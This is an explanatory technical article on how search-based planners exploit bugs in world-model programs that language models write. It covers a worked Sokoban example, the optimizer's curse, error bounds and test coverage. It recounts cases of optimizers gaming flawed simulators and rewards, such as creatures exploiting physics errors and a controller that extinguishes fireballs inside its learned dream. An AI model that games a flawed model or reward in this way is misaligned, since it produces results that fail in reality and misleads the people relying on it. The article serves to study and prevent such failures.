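# How planners exploit bugs in world-model code that an agent has written for itself

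## World models written as code, and what it means to exploit one

A code world model is a computer program that predicts how an environment, such as a board game or a simulated robot, will respond to an agent's actions. A large language model usually writes the program from a description of the environment and a record of early experience in it. To plan, the agent uses a search algorithm that tries many sequences of actions in the program and picks the one with the best predicted result. The agent then carries out that sequence in the actual environment. If the program contains an error, the search can pick a plan whose good result occurs only in the program. This failure, called model exploitation, was a problem in machine learning well before language models could write simulators, and the early cases help explain the current ones.

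### Models and planners

A world model is anything that predicts the consequences of actions. Its core is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In chess, the state is the position and the action is a move. If the environment has no element of chance, the transition function can be written as s′ = f(s, a). The true environment is the game, simulator or physical system in which the agent's actions take effect. Its transition function is f, and the world model's is an approximation, f̂. Most world models also predict whether the episode has ended and the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

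A planner is the search procedure that uses the model. It passes the model a state and an action, gets back a predicted state, passes that state back in with another action, and continues until it has an imagined future with a total score. It then does the same for other action sequences and compares the totals.

Monte Carlo tree search, the usual planner for board games, grows a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, break each iteration into four phases. In selection, the algorithm walks down the existing tree, favouring moves that have done well but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. In expansion, it adds a new state at the edge. In simulation, it plays on from there to get a result, often with random moves. In backpropagation, it updates the average score of every move along the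 path. When time runs out, it returns the move with the best average. The method was a breakthrough in computer Go because it needs only the rules, with no knowledge of strategy, but the averages will be wrong if the rules are.

Random-shooting model-predictive control is cruder and suits robots better. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues used it on simulated walkers and swimmers in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017). The planner draws K random action sequences, each H steps long, predicts where each one leads, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best sequence. The robot executes only the first action, then observes its new state and plans again, which compensates for some of the model's error. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses the same method because the planner has no learned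 part of its own, so performance depends on the accuracy of the model.

### What the program must contain

In a code world model the transition function is ordinary source code, usually Python, and the planner calls it like any other function. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, lists the five functions that a tree search needs for a game in which both players see everything:

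- `initial_state()` returns the starting position.
- `legal_actions(state)` returns the moves open to the player.
- `apply_action(state, action)` returns the next state. This is the transition function.
- `is_terminal(state)` returns true if the game is over.
- `returns(state)` returns each player's final score, and has a meaning only once the game is over.

An error can sit in any of the five. A program may move every piece correctly and still score the final position wrongly.

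*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead asks for a single `step` function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode. Card games need two functions that neither design includes, because a player cannot see the whole state. One returns what each player observes, and the other infers from those observations which hands the opponent might hold.

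### Write, test, revise, plan, act

Three projects developed this approach. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that writes Python models of small grid worlds, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, while acting in them. The agent favors models in which the goal can be reached. Dainese and colleagues' method, GIF-MCTS (for "generate, improve and fix"), runs a tree search over drafts of the program, and a separate planner then searches for actions inside the finished draft. The researchers tested the method on 18 control tasks. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the idea to two-player games, including games with hidden cards.

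The DeepMind agent shows the whole cycle. It first plays a few games with random moves (five in the experiments) and records them. A language model, called the synthesizer, then writes the program from the written rules and the recordings. The system turns each recorded step into unit tests, which check whether the program gives the same next state, reward and legal moves as the recording. When a test fails, the synthesizer receives the error message and revises the code, and this repeats until every test passes or the budget of calls runs out. This check is the acceptance test, and how much it establishes is disputed. The agent then plays real matches, running 1,000 simulations of tree search inside the program before each move.

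Lehrach and colleagues write the model once, before play begins. After its first ten actions, WorldCoder calls the synthesizer to revise its program whenever the program conflicts with what has happened so far. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more recent agent that plays a suite of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent's plan executor runs each plan in the program and in the real game side by side and stops at the first step where the two differ.

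During the search, though, the planner can usually use only the program. In Aguilar Martín's set-up, it never consults the true game while searching. It may simulate hundreds of games to choose a single move, and none of them uses any information from outside the program.

People accept this because the method works well when the program is right. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the language model builds a simulation of the world instead of having to simulate the world itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning then requires only running some Python, with no further calls to a large network. Dainese and colleagues found that running the code was four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model to predict each step. The method also produces stronger play. In nine of ten games, Lehrach and colleagues' system matched or beat Gemini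 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. In Connect Four, Aguilar Martín found that a language model's code plus tree search beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

### Model exploitation

R̂(p) is the total reward the model predicts for a plan p, and R(p) is the reward p earns in the true environment. The planner looks for the plan with the highest R̂. Model exploitation occurs when the chosen plan's R̂ is higher than its R and the planner would not have chosen it without that overestimate.

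Exploitation requires an error that makes a bad plan score higher than the good ones. A program that adds ten points to every plan is inaccurate, but the planner still picks the right plan. A program that underrates a good plan can make the planner choose a worse one, but this isn't exploitation because the program hasn't overrated the plan the planner chose.

Suppose a synthesizer writes this for a maze game:

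```python
def apply_action(state, action):
    target = neighbouring_square(state, action)
    if is_wall(state, target):
        return state
    return move_agent(state, target)
```

The function handles walls correctly but has no rule for doors. In the true game, a locked door stands between the agent and the treasure, and the key is at the far end of the maze. In the program, the shortest route goes straight through the door. A planner that favours short routes returns that one, and in the true game the agent walks into the door and gets no further. The failure comes from the missing rule. The planner needs no cunning to exploit it, and does exactly what it would do with a correct model.

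The best-known early case involved a neural network. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train networks to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player dies. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller entirely inside those predictions, which they called a dream. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

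In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the dream monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. No movement does this in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons. The controller could read the predicting network's internal state and so could manipulate it, and its policy led it into situations unlike the training data, where the predictions were wrong.

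They also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and trained a fresh controller at each value:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy of random moves scored 210 in the real game. At the two lowest settings, the agent scored slightly less than that in the real game despite a nearly perfect score in the dream. More randomness made the dream harder to exploit, but too much made it too hard to learn from.

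At the lowest temperature, 0.10 (top row), the dream monsters never fired whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would therefore have scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer separated good policies from bad ones. The model was missing a rule of the game, much as the maze program was missing the door. The extinguished fireballs were a different fault, because there the controller steered the network into error.

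Planners still exploit neural models. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes a test that executes a planner's current plan after each round of search and counts the problems where an earlier plan succeeded but the final plan failed. On every problem where a comparison was possible (61 in one task and 21 in another), the model gave the failing plan the better score. By this measure, more than half of the planners tested needed repair.

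### Simulators that people wrote by hand

Older evidence suggests that this problem affects code as well as neural networks, even though a person can read code line by line. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who bred virtual creatures and control programs by simulated natural selection. Many of these experiments ran inside physics simulators that people had written.

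In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated block-bodied creatures to swim. His simulator used a simple method of numerical integration whose errors grew when parts moved fast, and selection favoured creatures that twitched small body parts quickly and shot through the water on energy created by those errors. When he bred for jumping, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air. Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler fault with soft robots. Their simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Tiny bodies evolved whose lowest cells sank into the ground during these long steps, before the collision code detected contact, and the corrective push upward made the bodies vibrate across the floor.

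Robert Feldt's 1997 case is the closest to a planner exploiting a faulty program. He was evolving control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the plane or the pilot.

Lehman and colleagues chose these anecdotes from 90 submissions for their interest, so they don't show how often such faults occur. People wrote the simulators, and a language model may make different mistakes. The anecdotes do show that a search can find errors that programmers overlooked in explicit, readable code.

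### Two things that are not model exploitation

Many famous stories of misbehaving agents concern faults in the true environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, separates agents that game a badly written reward from agents that exploit weaknesses in the environment itself. Sims's attempt to breed walkers is an example of a bad reward. He scored creatures by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The simulator handled the fall properly, but the score was a poor measure of walking. As an example of a weak environment, Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek experiment in which the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" them over the hiders' walls because of a quirk in how the simulator applied forces.

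The trick works in both stories, since the falling creature gets its score and the surfing seeker finds the hiders. In model exploitation, the plan fails when the agent carries it out. One can usually tell the cases apart by carrying out the plan and comparing the actual reward with the predicted one.

Whether a case counts as model exploitation depends on which system is the true environment. Sims's swimmers never left the simulator, and they swam well by its rules, so they are examples of model exploitation only insofar as the simulator stood in for real water. Dharna and colleagues place the fireball case in the same category as box surfing, since the controller trained in the dream environment. The difference between the two cases matters to anyone who plans with a model, because the fireball policy, unlike box surfing, fails in the environment where it is meant to be used. By the same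 reasoning, a wrong `returns` function in a code world model is a case of model exploitation rather than a badly written reward, because the true game's rules determine the actual returns.

The name can also cause confusion, because researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory, use "code world model" for a language model trained on records of running Python programs. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studies this kind. The environment is a running program, an action is a line of code, and the state is the value of every variable. Given the line `z = f(3)`, the neural network predicts that `x` is now 3 inside the function, and then how each later line changes the variables. The world models in the work of Tang, Dainese, Lehrach and Aguilar Martín are instead programs that model a game or a machine.

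The two kinds of model therefore make different errors. Rahmani found that the network's wrong answers clustered on text strings, which it splits into tokens inconsistently. A Python interpreter running a game program handles strings exactly, so its errors come only from mistakes in the program. *Code World Model* (2026) discusses both lines of research but uses the name "code world model" for another design, in which a coding agent keeps track of a scene while a video model draws it.

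## How search turns a coding error into a failing plan

Sokoban is simple enough that a reader can follow an exploit by hand. The player has to push every box onto a goal square. A push moves one box one square, and it works only if the square on the far side of the box has no wall or other box in it. The program below, an invented example, checks that square for a wall but not for another box.

```python
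MOVES = {"up": (-1, 0), "down": (1, 0), "left": (0, -1), "right": (0, 1)}

def apply_action(state, action):
    player, boxes = state               # boxes is a set of squares
    dr, dc = MOVES[action]
    ahead = (player[0] + dr, player[1] + dc)
    beyond = (ahead[0] + dr, ahead[1] + dc)
    if ahead in WALLS:
        return state
    if ahead in boxes:
        if beyond in WALLS:             # the error is here
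            return state
        boxes = (boxes - {ahead}) | {beyond}
    return (ahead, boxes)

def is_terminal(state):
    player, boxes = state
    return boxes <= GOALS               # every box is on a goal
```

The faulty line should read `if beyond in WALLS or beyond in boxes:`. In the puzzle below, `@` is the player, `$` a box and `.` a goal.

```
#######
#     #
#@ $$.#
#   . #
#######
```

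Breadth-first search checks every one-move plan, then every two-move plan, and so on, and returns the first plan that solves the puzzle. With this program it returns "right, right, right". Only the middle row changes, and `*` marks a box on a goal:

```
           program     real game
start      #@ $$.#     #@ $$.#
right      # @$$.#     # @$$.#
right      #  @$.#     # @$$.#
right      #   @*#     # @$$.#
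```

The program predicts the first step correctly but gets the second wrong, when the player pushes the left box into the right one. It moves the box onto the occupied square. Because the program stores box positions in a set, which can't hold the same square twice, the two boxes become one. The third move pushes that box onto a goal, and since no other box is left, the program counts the puzzle as solved. In the real game, the second and third moves both fail.

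The shortest real solution takes nine moves: right, up, right, down, left, down, right, up, right. The search never reached plans of that length because the error had created a three-move solution in the world model.

The exploit also depends on the last line of the program. Suppose `is_terminal` checked that every goal holds a box (`GOALS <= boxes`) rather than that every box is on a goal. In the real game the two tests are equivalent, since there are as many boxes as goals. In the faulty program, a merged box can't fill two goals, so the search would reject the false solution and return a real one. The error in `apply_action` would remain, but it would do no harm in this puzzle.

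Working agents use the same stopping rule. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes an agent for unfamiliar puzzle games, includes the code for one of the agent's planners. The planner returns a path as soon as the learned program's reward function gives a positive reward and indicates that the game has ended. The agent has to carry out the path to learn whether it works.

### The selection effect

Even if a model overrates plans as often as it underrates them, the plan with the highest prediction will tend to be one that the model overrates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be a plan's true value and ṽ its estimated value, and suppose that each estimate is right on average. Let a be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan with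 the highest true value. Then

ṽₐ − vₐ ≥ ṽₐ − v_b ≥ ṽ_b − v_b

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the second because a has the higher estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, which is how far the chosen plan's estimate exceeds its true value, averages at least zero. This average is above zero whenever errors sometimes cause a worse plan to be chosen.

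The effect grows with the number of plans compared. If all the plans have the same true value and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. For 100 plans the figure is 2.5, and for 1,000 it is 3.2.

The average overstatement is largest when the plans' true values are equal, reaching 0.85 standard deviations for three plans. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation. Errors shared between plans also weaken the effect, and the program that adds ten points to every plan is the extreme case.

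Breadth-first search accepts the first plan that the program counts as a solution instead of ranking plans by score, but this kind of filter also selects for errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case with a single candidate that makes things worse by e. The measurement of its effect has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation e. If one accepts the candidate only when it appears to be an improvement, the average error in accepted cases is about 1.53e. When most candidates are bad, many of those that pass do so because of an error.

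Simple, readable models are also vulnerable. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) notes that the effect may be worse for restricted models such as linear regression than for black-box ones. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a good fit to the data doesn't prevent it either, because the optimizer can still exploit the errors that remain.

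### Rare errors and directed search

Normally distributed noise is a poor picture of a bug. A program with one wrong branch predicts most plans exactly and a few of them very badly. What matters then is whether the search comes across one of those few. If a random plan touches the bug with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independently drawn plans does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

There are 64 three-move plans in the Sokoban puzzle. Five of them trigger the bug by pushing one box into the other, so ten random plans have a 56% chance of including at least one of these. To benefit from the bug, a plan must also reach the false solution, and only one of the 64 does. Ten random plans have a 15% chance of including it, and a hundred have a 79% chance.

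Practical planners draw far more than a hundred candidate plans. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses a random-shooting planner that compares about 200 candidates at each of 80 steps, or about 16,000 per episode. If the draws were independent, a bug that one random plan in 10,000 triggers would appear in about 80% of episodes.

The formula doesn't apply to directed search, because each plan the search tries depends on the results of earlier ones. Breadth-first search finds the three-move exploit every time, since it goes through all the short plans. Monte Carlo tree search can take a while to find a rare error, but once a simulation returns a falsely high score, the selection rule sends more simulations down the same branch.

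More search can therefore make the plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* measured this in a neural world model, on 148 problems in which an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner revised its plan over repeated rounds. The share of plans that worked in the simulator fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the outcomes predicted by the model kept improving. Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data removed only some of the failures, because it could still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

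### Errors that attract, repel or do nothing

The planner favors plans whose results the program overstates. A missing precondition, like the one in the Sokoban program, usually causes this kind of error. The shortest real solution contains no blocked moves, so it also works in the faulty program. The program adds false solutions to the real one, so its best plan can never look worse than the best real plan. In a two-player game, the same mistake can also make the planner too cautious, because the program may allow the opponent illegal moves.

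A planner can return a failing plan even when the program models every move correctly, if the program is wrong about when the game ends. Suppose the Sokoban program handled pushes correctly but ended the game as soon as any box reached a goal. Breadth-first search would return a five-move plan that fills one goal. Every predicted position would match the real one, but the real game would not end after the fifth move.

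When an error makes an action look less effective than it is, the planner avoids that action, so the error can last indefinitely. Suppose the program checks for the second box but wrongly includes a rule that a box touching a wall can't move. The nine-move solution pushes a box along the bottom wall, so it fails in this program. Breadth-first search instead returns an eleven-move solution: up, right, right, right, down, up, left, left, down, right, right. That plan also works in the real game, and every prediction is correct. An agent that revises its program only after a wrong prediction would never find the mistake and would keep taking two extra moves.

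Language models sometimes invent rules. Aguilar Martín asked several to model a pendulum with a stop on one side, and a few of the programs they wrote included a second stop on the other side. Nothing in the recorded swings contradicted the second stop, so the programs passed their test.

Omitting a rule can make a program overvalue a position for one player and undervalue it for the other. In a small chess-like game that Aguilar Martín used, if both generals are still alive when the game reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. A program without this rule scores that ending as a draw, so a planner using the program is willing to let the game run out when it is behind and has no reason to aim for that ending when it is ahead.

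Other errors make no difference because the planner never triggers them. Aguilar Martín checked a synthesized tic-tac-toe program against the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions. The program was correct about everything a search needs. It incorrectly listed legal moves in 880 finished positions, but a planner doesn't need moves once the game is over.

An error about a state that never occurs in the real game is sure to be harmless only if the planner can't reach that state in imagination either. A Sokoban position with one box left can't arise in the real puzzle, but the faulty program reaches it in two moves. Aguilar Martín gives an example of a harmless error, using a simulated object that freezes in place whenever it is about to enter a sticky patch. If a program correctly predicts every freeze, neither the object nor any imagined copy of it is ever inside the patch, so a mistake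 in the program about what happens there won't show up in a test run or affect a planner.

### A bound on the damage

One can turn this into a theorem. Let E, the disagreement region, be the set of state-action pairs on which the program and the true environment give different answers. Rescale returns so that the worst possible is 0 and the best is 1. Let J(f) be the average return when the planner searches with the true rules and J(f̂) the average when it searches with the program. In both cases the agent acts in the true environment. Finally, let q(E) be the probability that the planner queries its model on at least one pair in E during an episode. Aguilar Martín proves that

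|J(f) − J(f̂)| ≤ q(E)

for any planner whose choices depend only on the model's answers and a random seed.

We can prove this by running the two agents side by side, with the same random numbers for the planners, the environment and any opponent. Both planners start with the same query. If it lies outside E, they get the same answer and so make the same second query, and this continues as long as the queries stay outside E. If no query falls in E, the agents take the same actions and earn the same return, so the returns can differ only in episodes where some query falls in E. Both planners make their first such query at the same point, so these episodes have the same probability, q(E), for both. The returns in these episodes differ by at most 1, so the average difference is at most q(E).

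If the program is exactly right, E is empty and the planner loses nothing. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a case of this. A planner that looked three moves ahead scored 7.5 whether it used an exact synthesized program or the true environment, while a simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0. A planner that looked two moves ahead using a language model's guesses at the next state scored 0.0, while random actions scored 3.8. However, some of the language model's replies were unreadable, and the planner treated those as predictions that nothing would change.

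The bound has to count queries about imagined states as well as real ones. In the example with the invented rule about walls, the agent never pushes a box that touches a wall, so its real moves never enter E. Counting only those moves would give a probability of zero and wrongly suggest that the rule does no harm. But the search did query the forbidden push, and it chose the longer route because the model predicted that the box would stay put.

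The bound is only an upper limit on the loss. If the planner queries E in 1% of episodes, the wrong program can reduce the return by at most 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, however bad the error is. If it queries E in every episode, the loss can be anything from zero to the whole return. The Sokoban program with the alternative ending test loses nothing, because the search still returns a real solution even though it runs into the merged boxes every time. A wrong model can even do better than the right one. In one of Aguilar Martín's tests, a planner whose model left out a patch of extra drag pushed through it to a large reward, while the planner with the true model often took a smaller one.

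In practice, q(E) is often close to 1. Aguilar Martín's random-shooting planner makes around 8,000 queries per action, so the bound gives little protection unless the error is very hard to reach. The bound also requires exact agreement outside E. In a physics program, a tiny numerical difference can change which of 200 candidates ranks first, and the two agents may act differently from then on.

### Why a small average error gives no protection

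An older result, the simulation lemma, looks at how wrong the model is instead of where the planner searches. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work on exploration from 2002. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Let ε_R be the largest error in the model's predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in its next-state probabilities, where one adds up the differences over all possible next states. If V is the value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the true environment and V̂ its value in the model, then from any starting state

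|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The policy that scores best in the model can be worse than the truly best policy by up to twice this amount, because the model may overestimate the policy it favors and underestimate the truly best one.

Both ε terms are worst cases. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes them out as maxima over every state and action. This makes the lemma nearly useless for a program with a wrong branch. If a deterministic program predicts the wrong next state, it puts all the probability in the wrong place, and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. With γ = 0.99 no policy can earn more than 100, yet the lemma allows an error of 9,900. Lobel and Parr derive the tightest possible version,

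|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which for the same program gives 99 out of 100. A single wrong transition anywhere is enough to produce that figure.

The average error can't replace the maximum in the formula, because the planner doesn't choose state-action pairs at random. If a program is wrong on one state-action pair in a million, its average transition error is 0.000002, which the original formula would turn into a bound of about 0.01 out of 100. But if the wrong pair opens a false shortcut, the best plan in the program uses that shortcut.

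The average error that matters is the one over the policy's own behaviour. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that bounds the difference in a policy's value between two environments by the distance between the distributions of trajectories it produces in them. One can't measure this distance in advance on recorded data, because the planner picks its policy only after the program is finished. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), which recovers simulator programs from recorded interaction, accordingly treats accurate one-step prediction as necessary but not sufficient for planning. It judges a program by whether a planner can use it to get from new starting points to new goals.

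### The same error under different planners

The damage depends on what the planner queries, so the same faulty program can ruin one planner and leave another unharmed. Aguilar Martín saw this with a simulated cart whose model lacked a wall. The false reward lay far away on the other side. When the planner drew a separate random action for each time step, left and right pushes largely cancelled out, and the imagined cart stayed near its start. No candidate plan reached the wall's position, so the planner behaved as it did with the true model. It exploited the missing wall when each random action lasted several steps and it also tried pushing one way throughout.

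The cross-entropy method is a more selective planner than random shooting. It draws a batch of plans, keeps the best few, draws new plans similar to those and repeats. Aguilar Martín ran it on the same cart and on the pendulum. When planning with the faulty model, random shooting lost nearly all of the return it would have gained over random actions with the true model, while the cross-entropy method lost almost none throughout. The cross-entropy method also searched less far. With the wall at a middle distance, 0.6% of its imagined runs crossed the wall, compared with 25% for random shooting.

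This is weak evidence that the method is safe. Aguilar Martín tested only one configuration, and a planner that misses a distant false reward can also miss a distant real one. On the pendulum with the true model, the cross-entropy method earned between 15.4 and 16.5, while random shooting earned 20.1. The small loss also doesn't follow from the query bound. With the wall further out, a first sample of 6,400 imagined runs contained no crossings, but a sample of 1.28 million contained 18.

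The cross-entropy method does exploit errors in neural models. In the two-room task from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, its final plan failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. For a planner that averages its candidates, giving more weight to the better ones, the figure was 68% with the same model. With a different neural model of the same kind of task, the figures were 14% and 32% respectively. On some other tasks, the cross-entropy method's final plan solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved, so the result depends on the combination of model, task and planner.

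Replanning after every step makes up for some of a model's errors, but not for an error that lies directly between the agent and a false reward. Aguilar Martín's cart drove into the wall that was missing from its model, stopped, and made the same plan again at every step until the episode ended. The Sokoban player would do the same, because the failed plan leaves it next to the left box, and the shortest solution from there in the unchanged program is "right, right".

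## Why a program that passes its tests can still be wrong where it matters

An acceptance test would probably catch the faulty Sokoban program. A random player pushes one box into the other within three moves in about 8% of play-throughs, so forty play-throughs would have at least a 96% chance of exposing the error. The errors that get through are those that a planner reaches but random play rarely does.

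### What the tests check

Lehrach and colleagues build a test from five random games. The target score is 100%, but revision stops after 500 calls to the language model. For the card game gin rummy, the programs never scored above about 80%, but the agent still used them to play.

GIF-MCTS, the method of Dainese and colleagues, scores each draft of the program by how well the draft predicts recorded transitions, with equal weight on the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. When the budget runs out, it returns the best draft, even if that draft's score isn't perfect. The recordings include both high-scoring and poor play.

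Aguilar Martín tests programs on 40 random play-throughs, requires a perfect score and allows up to five rounds of revision. The synthesizer also receives the same 40 play-throughs as examples, so passing only shows that a program matches data the synthesizer already had.

Lehrach and colleagues also measured accuracy on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games, in which each player either moved at random or used tree search with the true rules. These games were not used to decide whether to accept a program, so they show what the five random games had missed. The programs for Connect Four and a small chess-like game again scored 100%, but the programs for Bargaining and Hand of War fell from 100% to about 98%. In a harder version, where the recordings left out all hidden information, the function that infers the hidden part of the state in Bargaining passed all its training tests but got only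 67% of the new cases right.

### The chance of missing a rule

Let r be a rule's rarity, the probability that one random play-through triggers it. Each play-through misses the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent ones all miss it with probability

P(miss) = (1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Nr)

Only play-throughs in which the rule changes something count towards r. In Aguilar Martín's version of the chess-like game, the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. About 5% of 3,000 random games got that far, but most of those ended with equal numbers of pieces and were draws under either set of rules. The rule changed the result in 76 games, so r = 76/3,000 = 0.0253.

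| Random play-throughs (N) | Chance that none triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 40 | 36% |
| 80 | 13% |
| 200 | 0.6% |

Getting the chance below 5% takes about 3/r games, or just under 120 here. Only new games count, so checking a revised program against the same 40 leaves N at 40. The thousand-plus moves recorded in those games don't help either, since the rule may not affect any of them.

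If a program omits two rules, the chance that N play-throughs miss both is (1 − r∪)ᴺ, where r∪ is the probability that a play-through triggers at least one of them. Multiplying the two separate chances is correct only if the rules are triggered independently. Aguilar Martín found that they often aren't, in a simulation with two sticky patches. In some layouts, an object that got stuck on the near patch rarely reached the far one. In another, an object that reached the far patch usually touched the near one too.

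Actual tests follow the formula closely. When about 1% of random runs touched a wall, the formula predicted that 66% of 40-run tests would accept a program with no wall, and 67% of 300 simulated tests did. The pattern also holds when a language model writes the program. Aguilar Martín had a model write 20 programs for the chess-like game from a description that left out the piece-count rule. Nine of the ten programs passed when the rule never came up in the sample, and none of the other ten passed when it did.

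### Why a better score can't help

One might hope that a cleverer way of scoring programs would favour the correct one. It can't if the sample never touches the rule.

Let f be the correct program and g the same program with one rule missing. They differ only on state-action pairs where that rule applies. If the sample contains none of these, then f(s, a) = g(s, a) for every sampled pair, and any score calculated from a program's outputs on the sample, such as the pass rate, the average error or the likelihood of the data, will be the same for both. Any reason to prefer f has to come from somewhere else, such as the written rules or the synthesizer's prior knowledge. A preference for shorter programs would usually favor g, because it has less code.

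The argument applies to any learner. Aguilar Martín fitted a linear regression to runs in which a simulated cart never touched the wall. The fit was accurate to about 15 decimal places and passed the strictest test, but it predicted that the cart would go through the wall.

A language model may have seen similar games or machines in training, and that prior knowledge can fill the gap. It can also fill it wrongly, as with the invented second stop on the pendulum, and the sample can't rule that out either. The proof doesn't cover a score computed by running the program forward from its own predictions, because the program may then reach states that aren't in the sample, but no recording shows what should happen in those states.

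### Expected harm

An omitted rule does damage only if the test misses it and the planner then suffers from its absence. This gives the formula

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

where the play cost is the loss in win rate or return from planning with the wrong program instead of the true rules. Aguilar Martín traced the curve by changing the move limit in the chess-like game. A lower limit lets more random games reach it, which makes the rule more common. The harm figures below are expected losses in win rate, so 0.043 means 4.3 percentage points.

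| Move limit | Rarity r | Harm, N = 20 | Harm, N = 40 | Harm, N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.208 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 60 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 80 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 120 | 0.011 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 140 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

The harm is close to zero when the rule is common, rises steeply as the rule becomes rarer, and levels off at the full loss in play. With a larger test, the steep rise happens at rarer rules.

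Aguilar Martín measured the rarity separately at each limit but used a single play cost of 0.12, a round figure within the range of the measurements. Aguilar Martín kept the play cost constant because competent players reached the limit about equally often wherever it was. They reached it in 18%, 24% and 28% of games at limits of 30, 60 and 100, differences too small to be reliable with 120 games each. For random players, the share fell from 44% to 13% to 7%.

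The evidence from the cart is firmer because Aguilar Martín measured the loss in play at every wall position. The loss stayed between 0.98 and 1.03, on a scale where 1 is the full gain from planning with the true model rather than acting randomly. With 40 runs in the test, the expected harm was 0.003 when the wall was 4 units from the centre of the track, 0.17 at 6 units, 0.65 at 8 and 0.89 at 10.

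Splitting the harm into two factors requires a condition. Let X be the play cost of whatever program the synthesizer produces, and let G be the event that the test accepts it. The expected harm is always

E[X | G] × P(G)

that is, the average cost of the accepted programs times the chance of acceptance. One can replace E[X | G] with the overall average E[X] only if cost and acceptance are uncorrelated. That holds for a single fixed program, whose cost never varies. It can fail when a language model writes a new program from each sample. On the cart, 61 accepted programs whose description had left out the wall had an average play cost of 0.508. When the sample did include the wall, the synthesizer usually added it, and the program then cost nothing. Assuming a cost of 1 for every accepted program would roughly double the estimate.

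The formula also leaves out rules that appear in the sample but that the synthesizer fails to write, so the total harm can be higher.

### Testing on fresh play-throughs

An obvious improvement is to test the finished program on play-throughs that the synthesizer hasn't seen. Suppose the synthesizer works from N₁ play-throughs and the test uses N₂ new ones. A program that lacks the rule because the first sample missed it will pass only if the second sample misses it too. The probability of both is

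(1 − r)^N₁ × (1 − r)^N₂ = (1 − r)^(N₁ + N₂)

This assumes that a program written from a first sample that doesn't trigger the rule will always lack the rule, and that such a program fails whenever the second sample triggers it. Aguilar Martín checked both assumptions on 60 programs written from such samples. All 60 lacked the rule. The second sample triggered the rule in 35 cases, and all 35 programs failed. The other 25 passed.

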